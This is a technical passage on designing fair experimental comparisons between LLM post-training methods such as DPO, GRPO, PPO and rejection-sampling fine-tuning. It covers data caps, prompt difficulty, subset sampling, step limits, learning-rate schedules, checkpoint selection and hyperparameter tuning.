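A cap on prompts limits the variety of questions, a cap on labels limits what someone has to write or pay for, and a cap on responses limits how much text an arm can learn from. One label can support more training in some arms than in others. A checker can use the stored answer 69 to mark any number of responses to the pencil problem, so GRPO needs only one label for that problem throughout the run. A person's verdict on a preference pair covers only that pair. DPO can avoid this limit if a checker builds its pairs, since three right and five wrong responses to one prompt make 15 pairs. In classic PPO, 1,000 labelled pairs train the reward model, which can then score responses to prompts that nobody has labelled.

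Methods given the same number of prompts and responses can still differ in how many optimizer steps they take and how many tokens they train on. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which samples responses from the starting model once and trains it to imitate the correct ones. Both methods had the same 100 prompts and 19,200 responses each. On prompts of mixed difficulty, RFT kept only the 7,961 correct, non-duplicate responses and trained on them several times, taking 1,992 optimizer steps. GRPO used all 19,200 responses once, in 300 steps, but trained on more tokens (23.0 million compared with 15.9 million for RFT).

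Repeated passes through the data (epochs) also affect the methods differently. DPO can keep widening the gap between the same two responses, but a pair's weight in the gradient drops to 0.05 once the bracket in the loss reaches 3, so later passes add little from pairs the policy already ranks correctly. A prompt stays useful to GRPO until the policy almost always solves it. *Learning from Less* (Bauer, Walshe and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of reinforcement learning on mathematics in which up to 25 passes over the same data worked nearly as well as new data.

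### How difficulty limits what GRPO can learn

Suppose the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$ and samples $G$ independent rollouts, which a checker marks 1 or 0. All of them succeed with probability $p^G$, and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. GRPO learns from neither kind of group, so the chance of no reward signal is

$$P(\text{no signal})=p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

The table gives this probability for three success rates. Its last column shows how many responses a researcher must sample, on average, to get one right and one wrong answer for a DPO pair.

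| Success rate $p$ | No signal, 8 rollouts | No signal, 16 rollouts | Samples for one DPO pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 85% | 72% | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1% | below 0.01% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 10 |

With eight rollouts per prompt, GRPO gets about 150 useful groups on the first pass from 1,000 prompts that each have a success rate of 0.02, and about 990 if each has a success rate of 0.5. A subset's average success rate can be a poor guide to the number of useful groups. If the policy always solves half of the prompts and never solves the others, the average is also 0.5, but GRPO learns nothing from the reward.

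A checker-labelled DPO pair also needs one right and one wrong response, so eight samples fail to produce a pair exactly when they would give GRPO no signal. But the researcher can keep sampling until they get a pair, and DPO can then reuse it on every pass. GRPO needs a newly sampled success each time it visits the prompt. If $p$ stays at 0.02, three visits with eight samples each have only a 38% chance of giving a signal at least once.

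The restriction doesn't apply when people or a judge model label the pairs, because they can prefer one wrong answer to another. The same 1,000 hard prompts could then yield 1,000 DPO pairs but only 150 useful GRPO groups, although a preference between two wrong answers may teach the model little arithmetic.

Success rates also change during training. Chaudhry sampled eight responses per prompt from the starting model, and for 27 of the 100 mixed prompts they were all right or all wrong. This is close to the 26–29% of groups that gave no signal in the first 25 steps of GRPO training. In the last 25 steps that share rose to 61–70%, so GRPO was learning from only about a third of the responses it sampled.

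The formula assumes that the reward depends only on correctness, but Bauer and colleagues also gave a bonus of 0.1 for a well-formatted answer in two of their tasks. If all eight answers are wrong and only one earns the bonus, the group still provides a training signal, but only about formatting. GRPO's normalization gives the well-formatted answer an advantage of $+2.65$, the same as a lone correct answer would get.

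### Mixed difficulty in small datasets

The formula suggests that a subset should contain prompts of middling difficulty for the policy. Bauer and colleagues tested a related idea by training Qwen3-4B, an open four-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on 100, 200 or 500 examples. A program generated counting puzzles (for instance, how many integers from 1 to 100 are even and divisible by 3), graph problems, and questions about objects moving on a grid. The researchers graded each problem's difficulty by how many of ten language models solved it. Their easy sets came from the lowest difficulty grade, and their mixed sets drew about a third from each of three grades. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

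| Task and training set | Before training | 100 examples | 200 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Spatial, easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Spatial, mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

On the counting task, 100 mixed examples matched 500 easy ones, which is the basis for the paper's claim of up to five times the sample efficiency. On the graph task, easy sets did better at every size. Mixed sets contained larger graphs, and the policy often reached its 2,048-token limit before giving an answer the checker could read. On the spatial task, neither kind of set was consistently better.

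Each figure comes from a single training run. The 21.9% for 100 easy counting examples was measured after a collapse late in training, when the reward on held-out problems fell from 0.89 to 0.59, and a second run might not have collapsed. Accuracy on counting also fell when the mixed set grew from 200 to 500 examples, but the number of steps stayed at 300, so each example received fewer updates. The exact number is unclear because the paper doesn't specify whether its batch size of 8 counts prompts or responses. The run used each of the 500 examples about five times if it counts prompts, but ended before using all of them if it counts responses.

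Chaudhry repeated the counting comparison using the untuned base model, three seeds per arm, and a reward for correctness alone. Mixed prompts beat easy ones by 4.4 points under GRPO, but the three easy runs ranged from 70.0% to 77.7%, and the gap fell short of the threshold Chaudhry set in advance. On problems harder than any in training, the easy prompts led by 3.0 points. None of the easy runs finished below the untrained model's 67.3%, so the collapse did not recur under these settings.

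It is therefore plausible but unproven that mixed difficulty helps GRPO. GRPO's lead over RFT was steadier, at 8.4 points on easy prompts and 9.2 on mixed ones. The choice of subset here affected the comparison between methods less than the comparison between datasets.

### Training on a single example

The cap on prompts can be as low as one. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with GRPO on one geometry problem. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a pool of 1,209 problems that included the geometry problem gave the same score. PPO also worked with one example, averaging 33.8% over six benchmarks, compared with 35.4% with the whole pool.

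The training batch held 128 copies of the problem, and the policy sampled a group of eight responses to each, so one example supplied 1,024 rollouts per step. With another problem, about wind pressure on a sail, the policy began to overfit only after 1,400 steps, or about 1.4 million rollouts. The starting model gave the sail problem's stored answer, 12.8, in 6.3% of its samples. If the checker accepted only that answer, 59% of the first groups gave no training signal, which still left about 50 useful groups per step. DPO has no equivalent, because one stored pair would give it only two responses for the entire run.

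The paper attributes a large part of the improvement, with one example or with the whole pool, to better answer formatting, so much of the gain probably didn't come from learning mathematics. Training with no reward, only a term that encourages varied output, also raised MATH500 accuracy, to 63.4%. A three-billion-parameter Llama model gained much less from training on the wind problem, going from 40.8% to 45.8%.

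The choice of example also mattered. When Wang, Yang and colleagues trained on one problem at a time, the best checkpoint from each run scored between 64.0% and 74.4% on MATH500, excluding two problems on which the policy almost never earned a reward. To rank the candidates, they had first trained on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps and measured how much the accuracy on each one varied. The final run used one labelled example, but choosing it this way took 1,209 labels and an extra training run, so the number of examples in a subset can greatly understate the work behind it. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) goes further by constructing a synthetic problem that combines several subjects, and reports better results than with natural problems or larger datasets.

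### Annotation budgets and noisy results below 5,000 examples

Capping data rather than compute makes the most sense when people write the labels. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) estimate that training on one example costs at most \$0.0003, while human annotation costs \$0.50 to \$1. They split budgets of up to 15,000 labelled examples between supervised fine-tuning, which received 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the examples, and a later stage of DPO or GRPO. They tested models of up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, instruction following, summarization and helpfulness.

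On most tasks, the splits that kept at least 90% of the best score spanned 55–75% of the possible range. That threshold is loose for comparing methods. If the best split reaches 80% accuracy, one that reaches 72% still qualifies, and an eight-point gap would decide most comparisons between DPO and GRPO.

Below 5,000 examples the curves were noisy, accuracy sometimes fell as the number of examples grew, and the ranking of the splits changed from one size to the next. Wang, Verma and colleagues therefore left these sizes out of their main analysis. They attribute the noise to instability early in training, but this is hard to separate from a shortage of data because most of their runs made one pass with a batch size of 16, which allows only about 62 updates on 1,000 examples. A comparison capped at 1,000 examples falls in this noisy range, and its winner may change at 2,000 or 5,000. Running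 at least two sizes would reveal such a change.

The study counts a written demonstration, a DPO preference pair and a GRPO prompt as one example each, although GRPO sampled four responses per prompt. It also considers unequal prices for demonstrations and preference pairs. If a pair costs \$0.001 and a demonstration costs five times as much, \$10 divided equally buys 5,000 pairs but only 1,000 demonstrations, so equal numbers of each would cost very different amounts.

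### Drawing the subset

Even with the size fixed, a different draw of 1,000 examples from the same pool would give different scores. The score of arm $a$ on subset $s$ can be written as

$$Y_{a,s}=\mu_a+c_s+u_{a,s}+e_{a,s},$$

where $\mu_a$ is the arm's average over all possible subsets and $c_s$ is how much subset $s$ helps or hurts every arm. The term $u_{a,s}$ is the subset's additional effect on that arm in particular, and $e_{a,s}$ covers the remaining chance, including variation between training seeds. If both arms use the same subset, $c_s$ cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. This is a good reason to share the subset. But $u_{a,s}$ remains, because a draw with many very hard prompts may hurt GRPO more than DPO. One shared subset therefore supports a claim about that subset only.

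Drawing several subsets of the training data supports a broader claim than drawing one. Suppose GRPO's lead over DPO on five subsets is $+4$, $+1$, $-2$, $+3$ and $+1$ points. The mean is 1.4 and the standard deviation 2.3, so the standard error is $2.3/\sqrt5\approx1.0$. A 95% interval runs from about $-1.5$ to $+4.3$, so these results don't establish which method is better, although a researcher who had drawn only the first subset would have reported a four-point win for GRPO.

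Runs with different seeds don't always include this variation. Wang, Verma and colleagues ran checks with three seeds, each of which changed both the examples drawn and their order, so the spread combines the two effects. Chaudhry kept the prompts fixed across seeds, and all RFT runs also shared one set of sampled responses, so the spread between those runs understates how much RFT's score would vary with new prompts or sampled responses.

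A stratified draw reduces the variation by taking a fixed number of prompts from each level of difficulty. If a third of the pool is hard, a simple random draw of 100 prompts will usually contain between 24 and 43 hard ones, while a stratified draw always contains 33. For 1,000 prompts the typical fluctuation is only about 1.5 percentage points, so stratifying matters most for very small subsets. The levels should reflect the starting policy's own success rate, because that is the $p$ in the no-signal formula. Measuring this rate can take a lot of compute. Sampling eight responses to each of the 6,000 problems in Chaudhry's pool would produce 48,000 responses, two and a half times as many as a GRPO run used.

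Nested subsets help show how results change with the size of the training set. The researcher shuffles the pool once and takes the first 100, 200 and 500 prompts, so each larger set contains the smaller ones. With separate draws, a fall in accuracy at 500 could come from a worse set of examples. Nesting removes that explanation, but an unusual first 100 will affect every size, so the researcher needs to repeat the whole sequence with new shuffles.

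The subset must also leave out the test questions and their near-copies. Training on a version of the pencil problem with 9 boxes instead of 7 would still teach the method. Chaudhry separated training and test problems by the sequence of operations as well as by the problem itself. Overlap may affect arms differently even when they share a subset, since a DPO pair can contain a full worked solution while a checker needs only the final number. It is safest to remove test questions and their near-copies from the pool before drawing any subset.

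### Choosing which pairs to label

Random draws are not the only option, and a better selection rule can make the same number of labels more useful. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, study this for DPO. They propose generating many responses, which is cheap, and asking people to label only the most informative pairs. Under the assumptions of their model and with enough labels, the trained policy's shortfall from the best possible value of the common goal (reward minus the KL penalty) is, with high probability, at most

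$$\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelled pairs, $C$ is a constant and $D$ is the selection rule. The matrix $I$ measures how much the model's responses change as its parameters move in each direction, and $\Sigma_D$ measures how much information the selected pairs give about each direction. The dagger marks a generalized inverse, and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. With a single parameter the expression is $CI/(n\Sigma_D)$, so a rule that doubles the information per pair gives the same bound with half the labels. Both matrices depend on the best policy, which is unknown, so the practical version of the rule uses the starting model instead.

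Han and colleagues tested the rule on film reviews with GPT-2-large, an old and small model. In one experiment they chose 175 of 1,000 prompts to label, and in another they chose one pair from eight responses to each of 175 prompts. Both times, the selected pairs gave a higher reward than arbitrarily chosen ones at a similar KL divergence. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on half of a public set of 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, training on a selected half gave better results than training on an arbitrary half. None of these tests involved mathematics or a GRPO arm, so they provide little evidence on whether better pairs would let DPO catch up with GRPO in mathematics.

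They do show that the selection rule is part of the method. A DPO arm with carefully chosen pairs and a GRPO arm with random prompts differ in both algorithm and data selection, even if both have 1,000 labels. A comparison of recipes can allow each arm its own selection rule if it counts the compute used for selection. An ingredient comparison needs the same prompts and equal care in choosing them. The arms also differ in who generated the responses in the pairs.

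Applying one arm's filter to the other is a useful check. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict whether they could solve a question. It began GRPO on questions where the first rollouts disagreed, and included a supervised arm matched to this warm-up. GRPO still produced better predictions, scoring 0.84 against the supervised arm's 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1 with a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

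Chaudhry ran a similar check with the 73 prompts on which the starting model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. RFT scored 66.9% with these prompts and 69.6% with all 100, while GRPO scored 77.8%. Filtering the prompts therefore did not explain GRPO's lead over RFT. The same check would work for DPO, with one right and one wrong response to each of the 73 prompts.

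## Stopping after a fixed number of steps

If a researcher stops every arm after 300 optimizer steps, they compare only one point on each learning curve, which plots accuracy against training. Learning curves can cross, and when they do, the winner depends on where the researcher stops. This problem would remain even if each step used the same amount of compute in every arm, which it may not.

In a hypothetical comparison, two arms start from the same model, which solves 30% of the test problems. The quick arm improves rapidly and then levels off, reaching 45% after 100 steps, 52.5% after 300 and 59% after 3,000. The slow arm improves more gradually but for longer, reaching 40%, 50% and 66% at the same points. The two are tied at 55% after 500 steps. Accurate measurements would therefore show the quick arm ahead by 2.5 points in a study that stops at 300 steps, and the slow arm ahead by seven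 points in one that stops at 3,000.

These curves support three claims. The quick arm learns faster at first, which readings at 50 and 100 steps would show. It is also better at a budget of 300 steps, which is all that a single reading at step 300 can show. The slow arm ends higher, but only a much longer run or a reliable forecast could establish that. Someone with a budget of 300 steps should choose the quick arm regardless of what happens later, but it would be a mistake to call that arm better without stating the number of steps.

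### How the limit interacts with the learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and training scripts often vary it on a schedule that depends on the planned length of the run. A common schedule raises it steadily from zero over the first 10% of steps (the warm-up) and then lowers it along a cosine curve:

$$\eta_t=\frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi(t-w)}{T-w}\right)\quad\text{for } t\ge w.$$

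Here $\eta_{\max}$ is the peak learning rate, $T$ is the planned number of steps and $w$ is the number of warm-up steps. In a run planned for 300 steps, the warm-up ends at step 30 and the learning rate returns to zero by step 300. In a run planned for 3,000 steps, the warm-up lasts until step 300, when the learning rate reaches its peak.

Both runs average half the peak rate over those 300 steps, but the short run finishes with small updates, which let the weights settle after the noise of individual batches, while the long run is making its largest updates at step 300. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) from step 300 of a run planned for 3,000 steps will therefore often understate what a run planned for 300 could achieve.

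Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a larger model. They planned two passes through the fine-tuning data, with a cosine learning-rate schedule, but tested the model after one and a half. If the schedule was set to end at zero, the learning rate was then still about 18% of its peak. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuning scored 63.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 33.1% for GRPO trained on mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, fine-tuning scored 18.8% against GRPO's 35.3%. These figures don't show how the last half-pass would have changed either gap.

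A constant learning rate avoids the problem. After a warm-up of fixed length, the first 300 steps of a long run are equivalent to a 300-step run, so one run allows a fair comparison at every step limit. However, no checkpoint gets the settling phase, and a high constant rate may also make training less stable. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model, trained to fix software bugs, that collapsed around step 20 with a constant rate. The next version used a cosine schedule and stayed stable until Verma stopped it at step 146. But it also had a lower learning rate and stronger safeguards against collapse, so the schedule may not be the reason it stayed stable.

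### Three epochs of DPO and 300 steps of GRPO

Researchers often set different step limits for the methods they compare because of cost. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained models on their own solutions to medical exam questions and grade-school mathematics problems. In the main DPO experiments, each model went through three rounds of generating new pairs and training on them, with three passes over the pairs in each round. With an average of about 20,000 pairs per round and a batch size of 16, each model received roughly 11,500 updates. They trained the GRPO models for 300 steps because they found the training slow and costly. With a batch size of 14, those steps covered at most 4,200 prompts, or about half of the 8,300 available medical questions.

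The mismatch is less of a problem than it could be because the paper doesn't claim to compare DPO with GRPO. It compares its own version of DPO, which filters out repetitive solutions, with an earlier iterative version called IRPO. Separately, it compares four versions of GRPO, all trained for 300 steps. Each comparison is reasonably fair on its own.

Readers can still compare the two sets of results, since both are average accuracies for the same three Qwen2.5 models on the same two tests. Standard GRPO scores 69.2% and IRPO scores 68.0%. With the paper's improvements to both methods, DPO scores 73.4% and GRPO scores 70.7%. Readers can't conclude much about DPO and GRPO in general from either gap, because the DPO models had received about 38 times as many updates and the two improvements work differently.

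The paper directly compares supervised fine-tuning with its improved GRPO on the mathematics test. GRPO scores 2.9 points higher with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.7 higher with the 7-billion one, but 3.0 lower with the 3-billion one. Again, the fine-tuned models had completed three passes, while the GRPO models stopped at step 300.

Zhong and colleagues also point out that GRPO tends to shorten responses at first and lengthen them later, and that their runs may have ended during the first phase. Their improved GRPO produced answers 27% shorter than standard GRPO's, but it is unknown whether this difference would persist with longer training. They expect the improved version's accuracy to rise with more steps, which is plausible but untested.

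### Forecasting the rest of the curve

If early readings could predict late ones, a short run might say something about which arm ends higher. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested this by fitting an S-shaped curve to accuracy on held-out problems:

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_C$ is the accuracy after compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting accuracy, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the arm has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. A lower $C_{\text{mid}}$ or a higher $B$ makes an arm more efficient without changing its ceiling.

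The two imaginary arms follow this formula with $R_0=30\%$, $B=1$ and compute counted in steps. The quick arm has a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint of 100 steps, while the slow arm has a ceiling of 70% and a midpoint of 300 steps. At step 300 the slow arm has made half of its eventual gain.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a checker. They compared variants of online reinforcement learning, including GRPO but not DPO. Every 100 steps they sampled 16 responses to each of 1,000 held-out problems. In the largest run, they fitted a curve to the readings from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and trained for another 50,000. The fit gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the later readings stayed close to the predicted curve. Refitting with all the data raised the ceiling only to 65.5%. The choice of formula mattered, because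 a power law fitted to the same first half put the ceiling at 100%.

Khatri and colleagues also built a combined recipe, ScaleRL, and ran versions of it that each reverted one component. Each version trained for 16,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 8,000 predicted the rest well. Three repeats of the full recipe gave ceilings within 1.5 points of their average, so they treat ceilings that differ by less than two points as equal. By that standard, all the versions had about the same ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency.

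A component's effect can depend on the rest of the recipe. In an earlier experiment with a simpler recipe, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Removing that change from the full recipe for the eight-billion-parameter model made little difference.

Some of the curves did cross. Small batches led at first, but large ones overtook them and had a higher ceiling. Allowing longer responses also slowed early progress and raised the final score. In a short test of either setting, the option that did worse in the long run would have looked better.

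The forecasts worked for recipes that remained stable. The simpler baseline began to break down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its responses were hitting the length limit. Some other recipes levelled off or got worse with more training. The fitted curve can only rise towards its ceiling, so it can't predict a collapse.

Scale is another obstacle for small studies. Khatri and colleagues usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 1,000 steps, out of their fits because early readings often strayed from the curve in less stable runs. Including those readings barely changed the fit for the largest run. But a 300-step comparison would fall entirely within the part they usually discard, and would yield only three readings at their rate of one per 100 steps.

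Cheng and colleagues tested the formula at a smaller scale. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO, fitted curves to readings up to step 200, and then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the GPU-hours. They ran this test once with only mathematics problems and once with some programming problems added. They compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler formula in which accuracy rises by the same amount each time compute doubles, and so has no ceiling.

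Up to step 200, the S-shaped curve and the formula without a ceiling fitted almost equally well. After that, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while the mixed run began to level off as the S-shaped curve predicted. It was not clear from the first 200 steps which run would slow down. Predictions were fairly reliable for mathematics tests and less so for programming and planning.

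A short run says little about the ceiling, as the fitted values show. For the mathematics-only run on MATH500, the estimated ceiling was 100%, the highest value the fit allowed. On LiveCodeBench it was also 100%, with a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours. When a fit ends at this limit, the readings contain almost no information about the ceiling. With a few hundred steps, it is safer for researchers to claim only that one arm was better at that budget.

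### Training for too long

A high step limit can also be unfair, because an arm may pass its best point before it stops. Early work on this problem studied learned reward models, where a policy that is optimized heavily enough finds responses that score well without being better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this by using a large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller reward models on its labels. As a policy was optimized against a smaller model, the score it received from the large model rose at first and then fell.

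DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) reported a similar decline for DPO and related methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The decline often began before the policy had finished one pass over the preference pairs.

Later results suggest that the damage may not appear on a test that matches the training data. Zhong and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with IRPO. Over three rounds, its accuracy stayed between 91% and 92% on mathematics but fell from 52.6% to 41.3% on medical questions. With their filtered solutions, the medical score stayed at about 53.5%. More rounds of DPO therefore need not cause the decline, and the choice of training solutions seems to have mattered a great deal.

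Replacing a reward model with a checker doesn't remove the risk. Verma, whose book deals mainly with programmatic rewards, mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Khatri and colleagues' baseline broke down because responses that hit the length limit left less useful data in each batch. A late decline can thus come from a flawed reward, repeated data or unstable training, and these may affect each arm at a different time. If DPO peaks at step 200 and GRPO at step 2,000, any single limit is likely to stop one of them far from its peak.

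### Whole curves and more than one limit

The simplest remedy is to test each arm at regular intervals and publish the whole curve. This shows where the curves cross, which arms decline late and which are still improving when they stop. In the standard setup of Khatri and colleagues, evaluation added about a fifth to the sampling, with 16,000 evaluation responses for every 76,800 sampled for training. A small study can use proportionally fewer. Testing six checkpoints with four responses to each of 200 problems takes 4,800 responses, whereas a 300-step GRPO run with 64 prompts per batch and eight rollouts per prompt samples 153,600.

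Curves also let a researcher fix the score and compare the steps needed to reach it. The quick imaginary arm takes 200 steps to reach 50% accuracy and the slow one takes 300. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO in this way with its own method, which replaces the rewards in a group with their ranks. In summarization with an eight-billion-parameter model, GOPO at step 100 had reached the validation reward that GRPO had at the end of training. A judge model preferred GOPO's step-100 summaries to those of the final GRPO policy in 52% of comparisons. This near tie supports the claim that GOPO is faster, but not that it reaches a higher final score.

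When there isn't enough compute to measure whole curves, comparing the arms at two step limits is much better than using one. The limits should be far apart, such as 300 and 1,000 steps, because results at nearby limits will usually agree. If the same arm leads at both, the result is less likely to depend on the limit, although another arm could still overtake it later. If the lead changes, the report should give both results.

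With a decaying learning rate, each step limit needs its own run so that every schedule can finish. A design that uses less compute keeps the rate constant, saves a checkpoint at each limit and continues briefly from each one while lowering the rate to zero. The extra steps should count towards the budget, and every arm should follow the same procedure.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Another remedy is to save several checkpoints and report the best one, so that an arm doesn't lose merely because it trained past its peak. Every arm needs the same selection rule. Reporting GRPO's best checkpoint but DPO's last one would protect only GRPO from overtraining.

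The number of checkpoints to choose from also matters. Suppose all of an arm's checkpoints are equally good and each test score has independent random error with a standard deviation of two points. The highest of three scores will exceed the true accuracy by 1.7 points on average, and the highest of ten by 3.1. An arm with ten saved checkpoints would gain 1.4 points over an arm with three. In practice the bias is smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints tend to get the same questions right.

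Choosing the checkpoint on separate validation problems removes this bias from the reported score. The researcher picks the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and runs only that one on the test set. The researcher should specify in advance which steps are candidates, which measure to compare them on and how to break ties. If the arms have unequal step counts, the researcher could take a candidate at every tenth of the budget, so that each arm has ten candidates.

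The chosen step is also worth reporting. If an arm's best checkpoint is its last, the arm was probably still improving and may have lost the comparison because it needed more time. An arm that peaks early gained nothing from the rest of its budget, and a shorter schedule might suit it better.

### Stopping at the same KL divergence

Some methods move the policy further per step than others, and this can give them an early lead. GOPO illustrates the problem. It gives the best of $G$ responses an advantage of 2 and the worst $-2$, with the others evenly spaced between them. GRPO's advantages always have a variance of 1 when the rewards differ, but GOPO's have a variance of

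$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)},$$

or 1.71 for the groups of eight in the experiments. Under the assumptions that Choi and colleagues make, the random part of the squared gradient is larger by the same factor. They also approximate the KL divergence between the policies before and after an update as $\tfrac12\eta^2 g^{\top}Fg$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ the gradient and $F$ a matrix that describes how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to each weight. Larger gradients therefore produce a steeper rise in KL, which Choi and colleagues also observe.

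This complicates the comparison at matched steps. GOPO's higher reward could come from its use of ranks or from moving away from the starting model faster, which GRPO might also do with a higher learning rate. (Optimizers such as Adam rescale gradients, which would weaken the effect.) Comparing checkpoints with the same KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the same prompts with the same sampling settings, helps to separate these explanations. If GOPO still has a higher reward, faster movement alone is a less convincing explanation.

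But matching arms on KL ignores how many steps each one took, so an arm that reaches a KL of 5 in 50 steps looks no better than one that takes 500. KL also doesn't distinguish useful changes from useless ones. Raising the probability of a correct response from 0.2 to 0.5 requires a KL of at least 0.22. Raising the probability that a response opens with "Sure" by the same amount has the same minimum, and may not improve accuracy. Longer responses can also accumulate more KL simply because they have more tokens.

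Methods may also peak at different KL distances. If one method does best at a KL of 2 and another at 10, stopping both at 2 favours the one that peaks early. Verma similarly warns against treating KL as a measure of ability. KL is best used as a second horizontal axis, with the same scores plotted once against compute and once against KL.

### A bake-off with two winners

Even when researchers compare whole curves, the winner can depend on which score they plot. Verma compared five ways of training a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router network sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. The model had 30 billion parameters, about three billion of them active for each token. Small changes in routing can make GRPO unstable in such models.

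One arm used standard GRPO. Another used GSPO, which calculates the probability ratio for a whole response instead of for each token. FREEZE kept the router's weights fixed, JITTER added noise to the router's choices, and COMBO combined GSPO with JITTER.

GSPO reached the highest peak reward during training, at 0.617, while COMBO ranked fourth and standard GRPO ranked last, at $-0.951$. But COMBO was the most accurate on held-out mathematics problems at matched steps. Its validation score rose from 0.508 at step 40 to 0.645 at step 60 and 0.653 at step 70, then levelled off. Verma concludes that no method can be called the winner until someone specifies the measure.

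The choice of measure explains only part of the reversal. Verma stopped COMBO at around step 50 because its entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's choices are, had fallen below a set limit. He later resumed the run, and most of the rise above 0.586 came then, but the training-reward ranking used a truncated log that ended near step 49. COMBO ranked fourth partly because the ranking covered less of its training, which also gave it fewer chances to record a high maximum.

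COMBO's validation lead also calls for caution, because elsewhere in the book JITTER scores 0.650, only 0.003 below COMBO's best. COMBO may have been faster without ending meaningfully higher. This is one practitioner's record, apparently with one run per method and no independent repeat, so it can't establish which stabilizer is best. It does show how an uneven stopping rule can enter a comparison unnoticed. The plan should include the rule for abandoning a run, along with the main measure and the step limit, and every ranking should include the full log of any run that breaks the rule and later resumes.

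## Sharing out the tuning effort

Before training starts, the experimenter chooses a learning rate, a batch size and perhaps ten other settings for each arm. Tuning means trying several combinations and keeping the one with the best validation score. A well-tuned arm can beat a poorly tuned one even when its method is no better. Unequal tuning is therefore a confound, meaning a difference between the arms, other than the method, that could explain the result.

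### Why a shared learning rate is not neutral

The same learning rate has different effects in different methods, so giving it to every arm doesn't make the comparison fair. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so one update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. The distance a weight travels over a run then depends on the number of updates and how consistent their directions are. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, 300 updates in the same direction move a weight by $3\times10^{-4}$. If the directions are random, the updates mostly cancel, and the typical movement is $\sqrt{300}\times10^{-6}\approx1.7\times10^{-5}$.

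Real runs fall between these extremes. DPO reuses the same pairs on every pass, while GRPO keeps generating new rollouts, so DPO's updates probably point in more similar directions. The same learning rate could therefore move a DPO policy much further from its starting point than a GRPO policy.

Xu and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for DPO and $10^{-5}$ for the policy in PPO. A shared rate of $10^{-5}$ would have been ten times what they chose for DPO, and a shared rate of $10^{-6}$ would probably have been too low for PPO. The right learning rate also depends on the rest of the setup. Vattikonda and colleagues trained their web agents with GRPO at $10^{-6}$. In *LLMZERO*, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started GRPO at $5\times10^{-5}$, but they used LoRA, which usually needs a higher rate.

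### The settings that matter most to each method

For DPO, the main settings are $\beta$ and the learning rate. $\beta$ determines how wide the gap between the two log-ratios must grow before a pair has little effect on training. A pair's weight falls to 0.05 at a gap of about 30 if $\beta=0.1$, but at about 6 if $\beta=0.5$. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move further, which makes a high learning rate riskier. When Xu and colleagues varied $\beta$ between 0.05 and 0.2 on a dialogue task, DPO's score from a separate reward model changed little, from 0.597 to 0.611. They kept the learning rate fixed, so its effect is unknown.

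PPO is sensitive to batch size, the value model and the weight of the KL penalty. In the same test, PPO scored 0.720 at $\beta=0.05$ and 0.629 at $\beta=0.2$, a much larger difference than DPO's. The value model needs its own learning rate, and if it lags behind the changing policy, its poor estimates make the advantages noisy. A larger batch averages out some of that noise.

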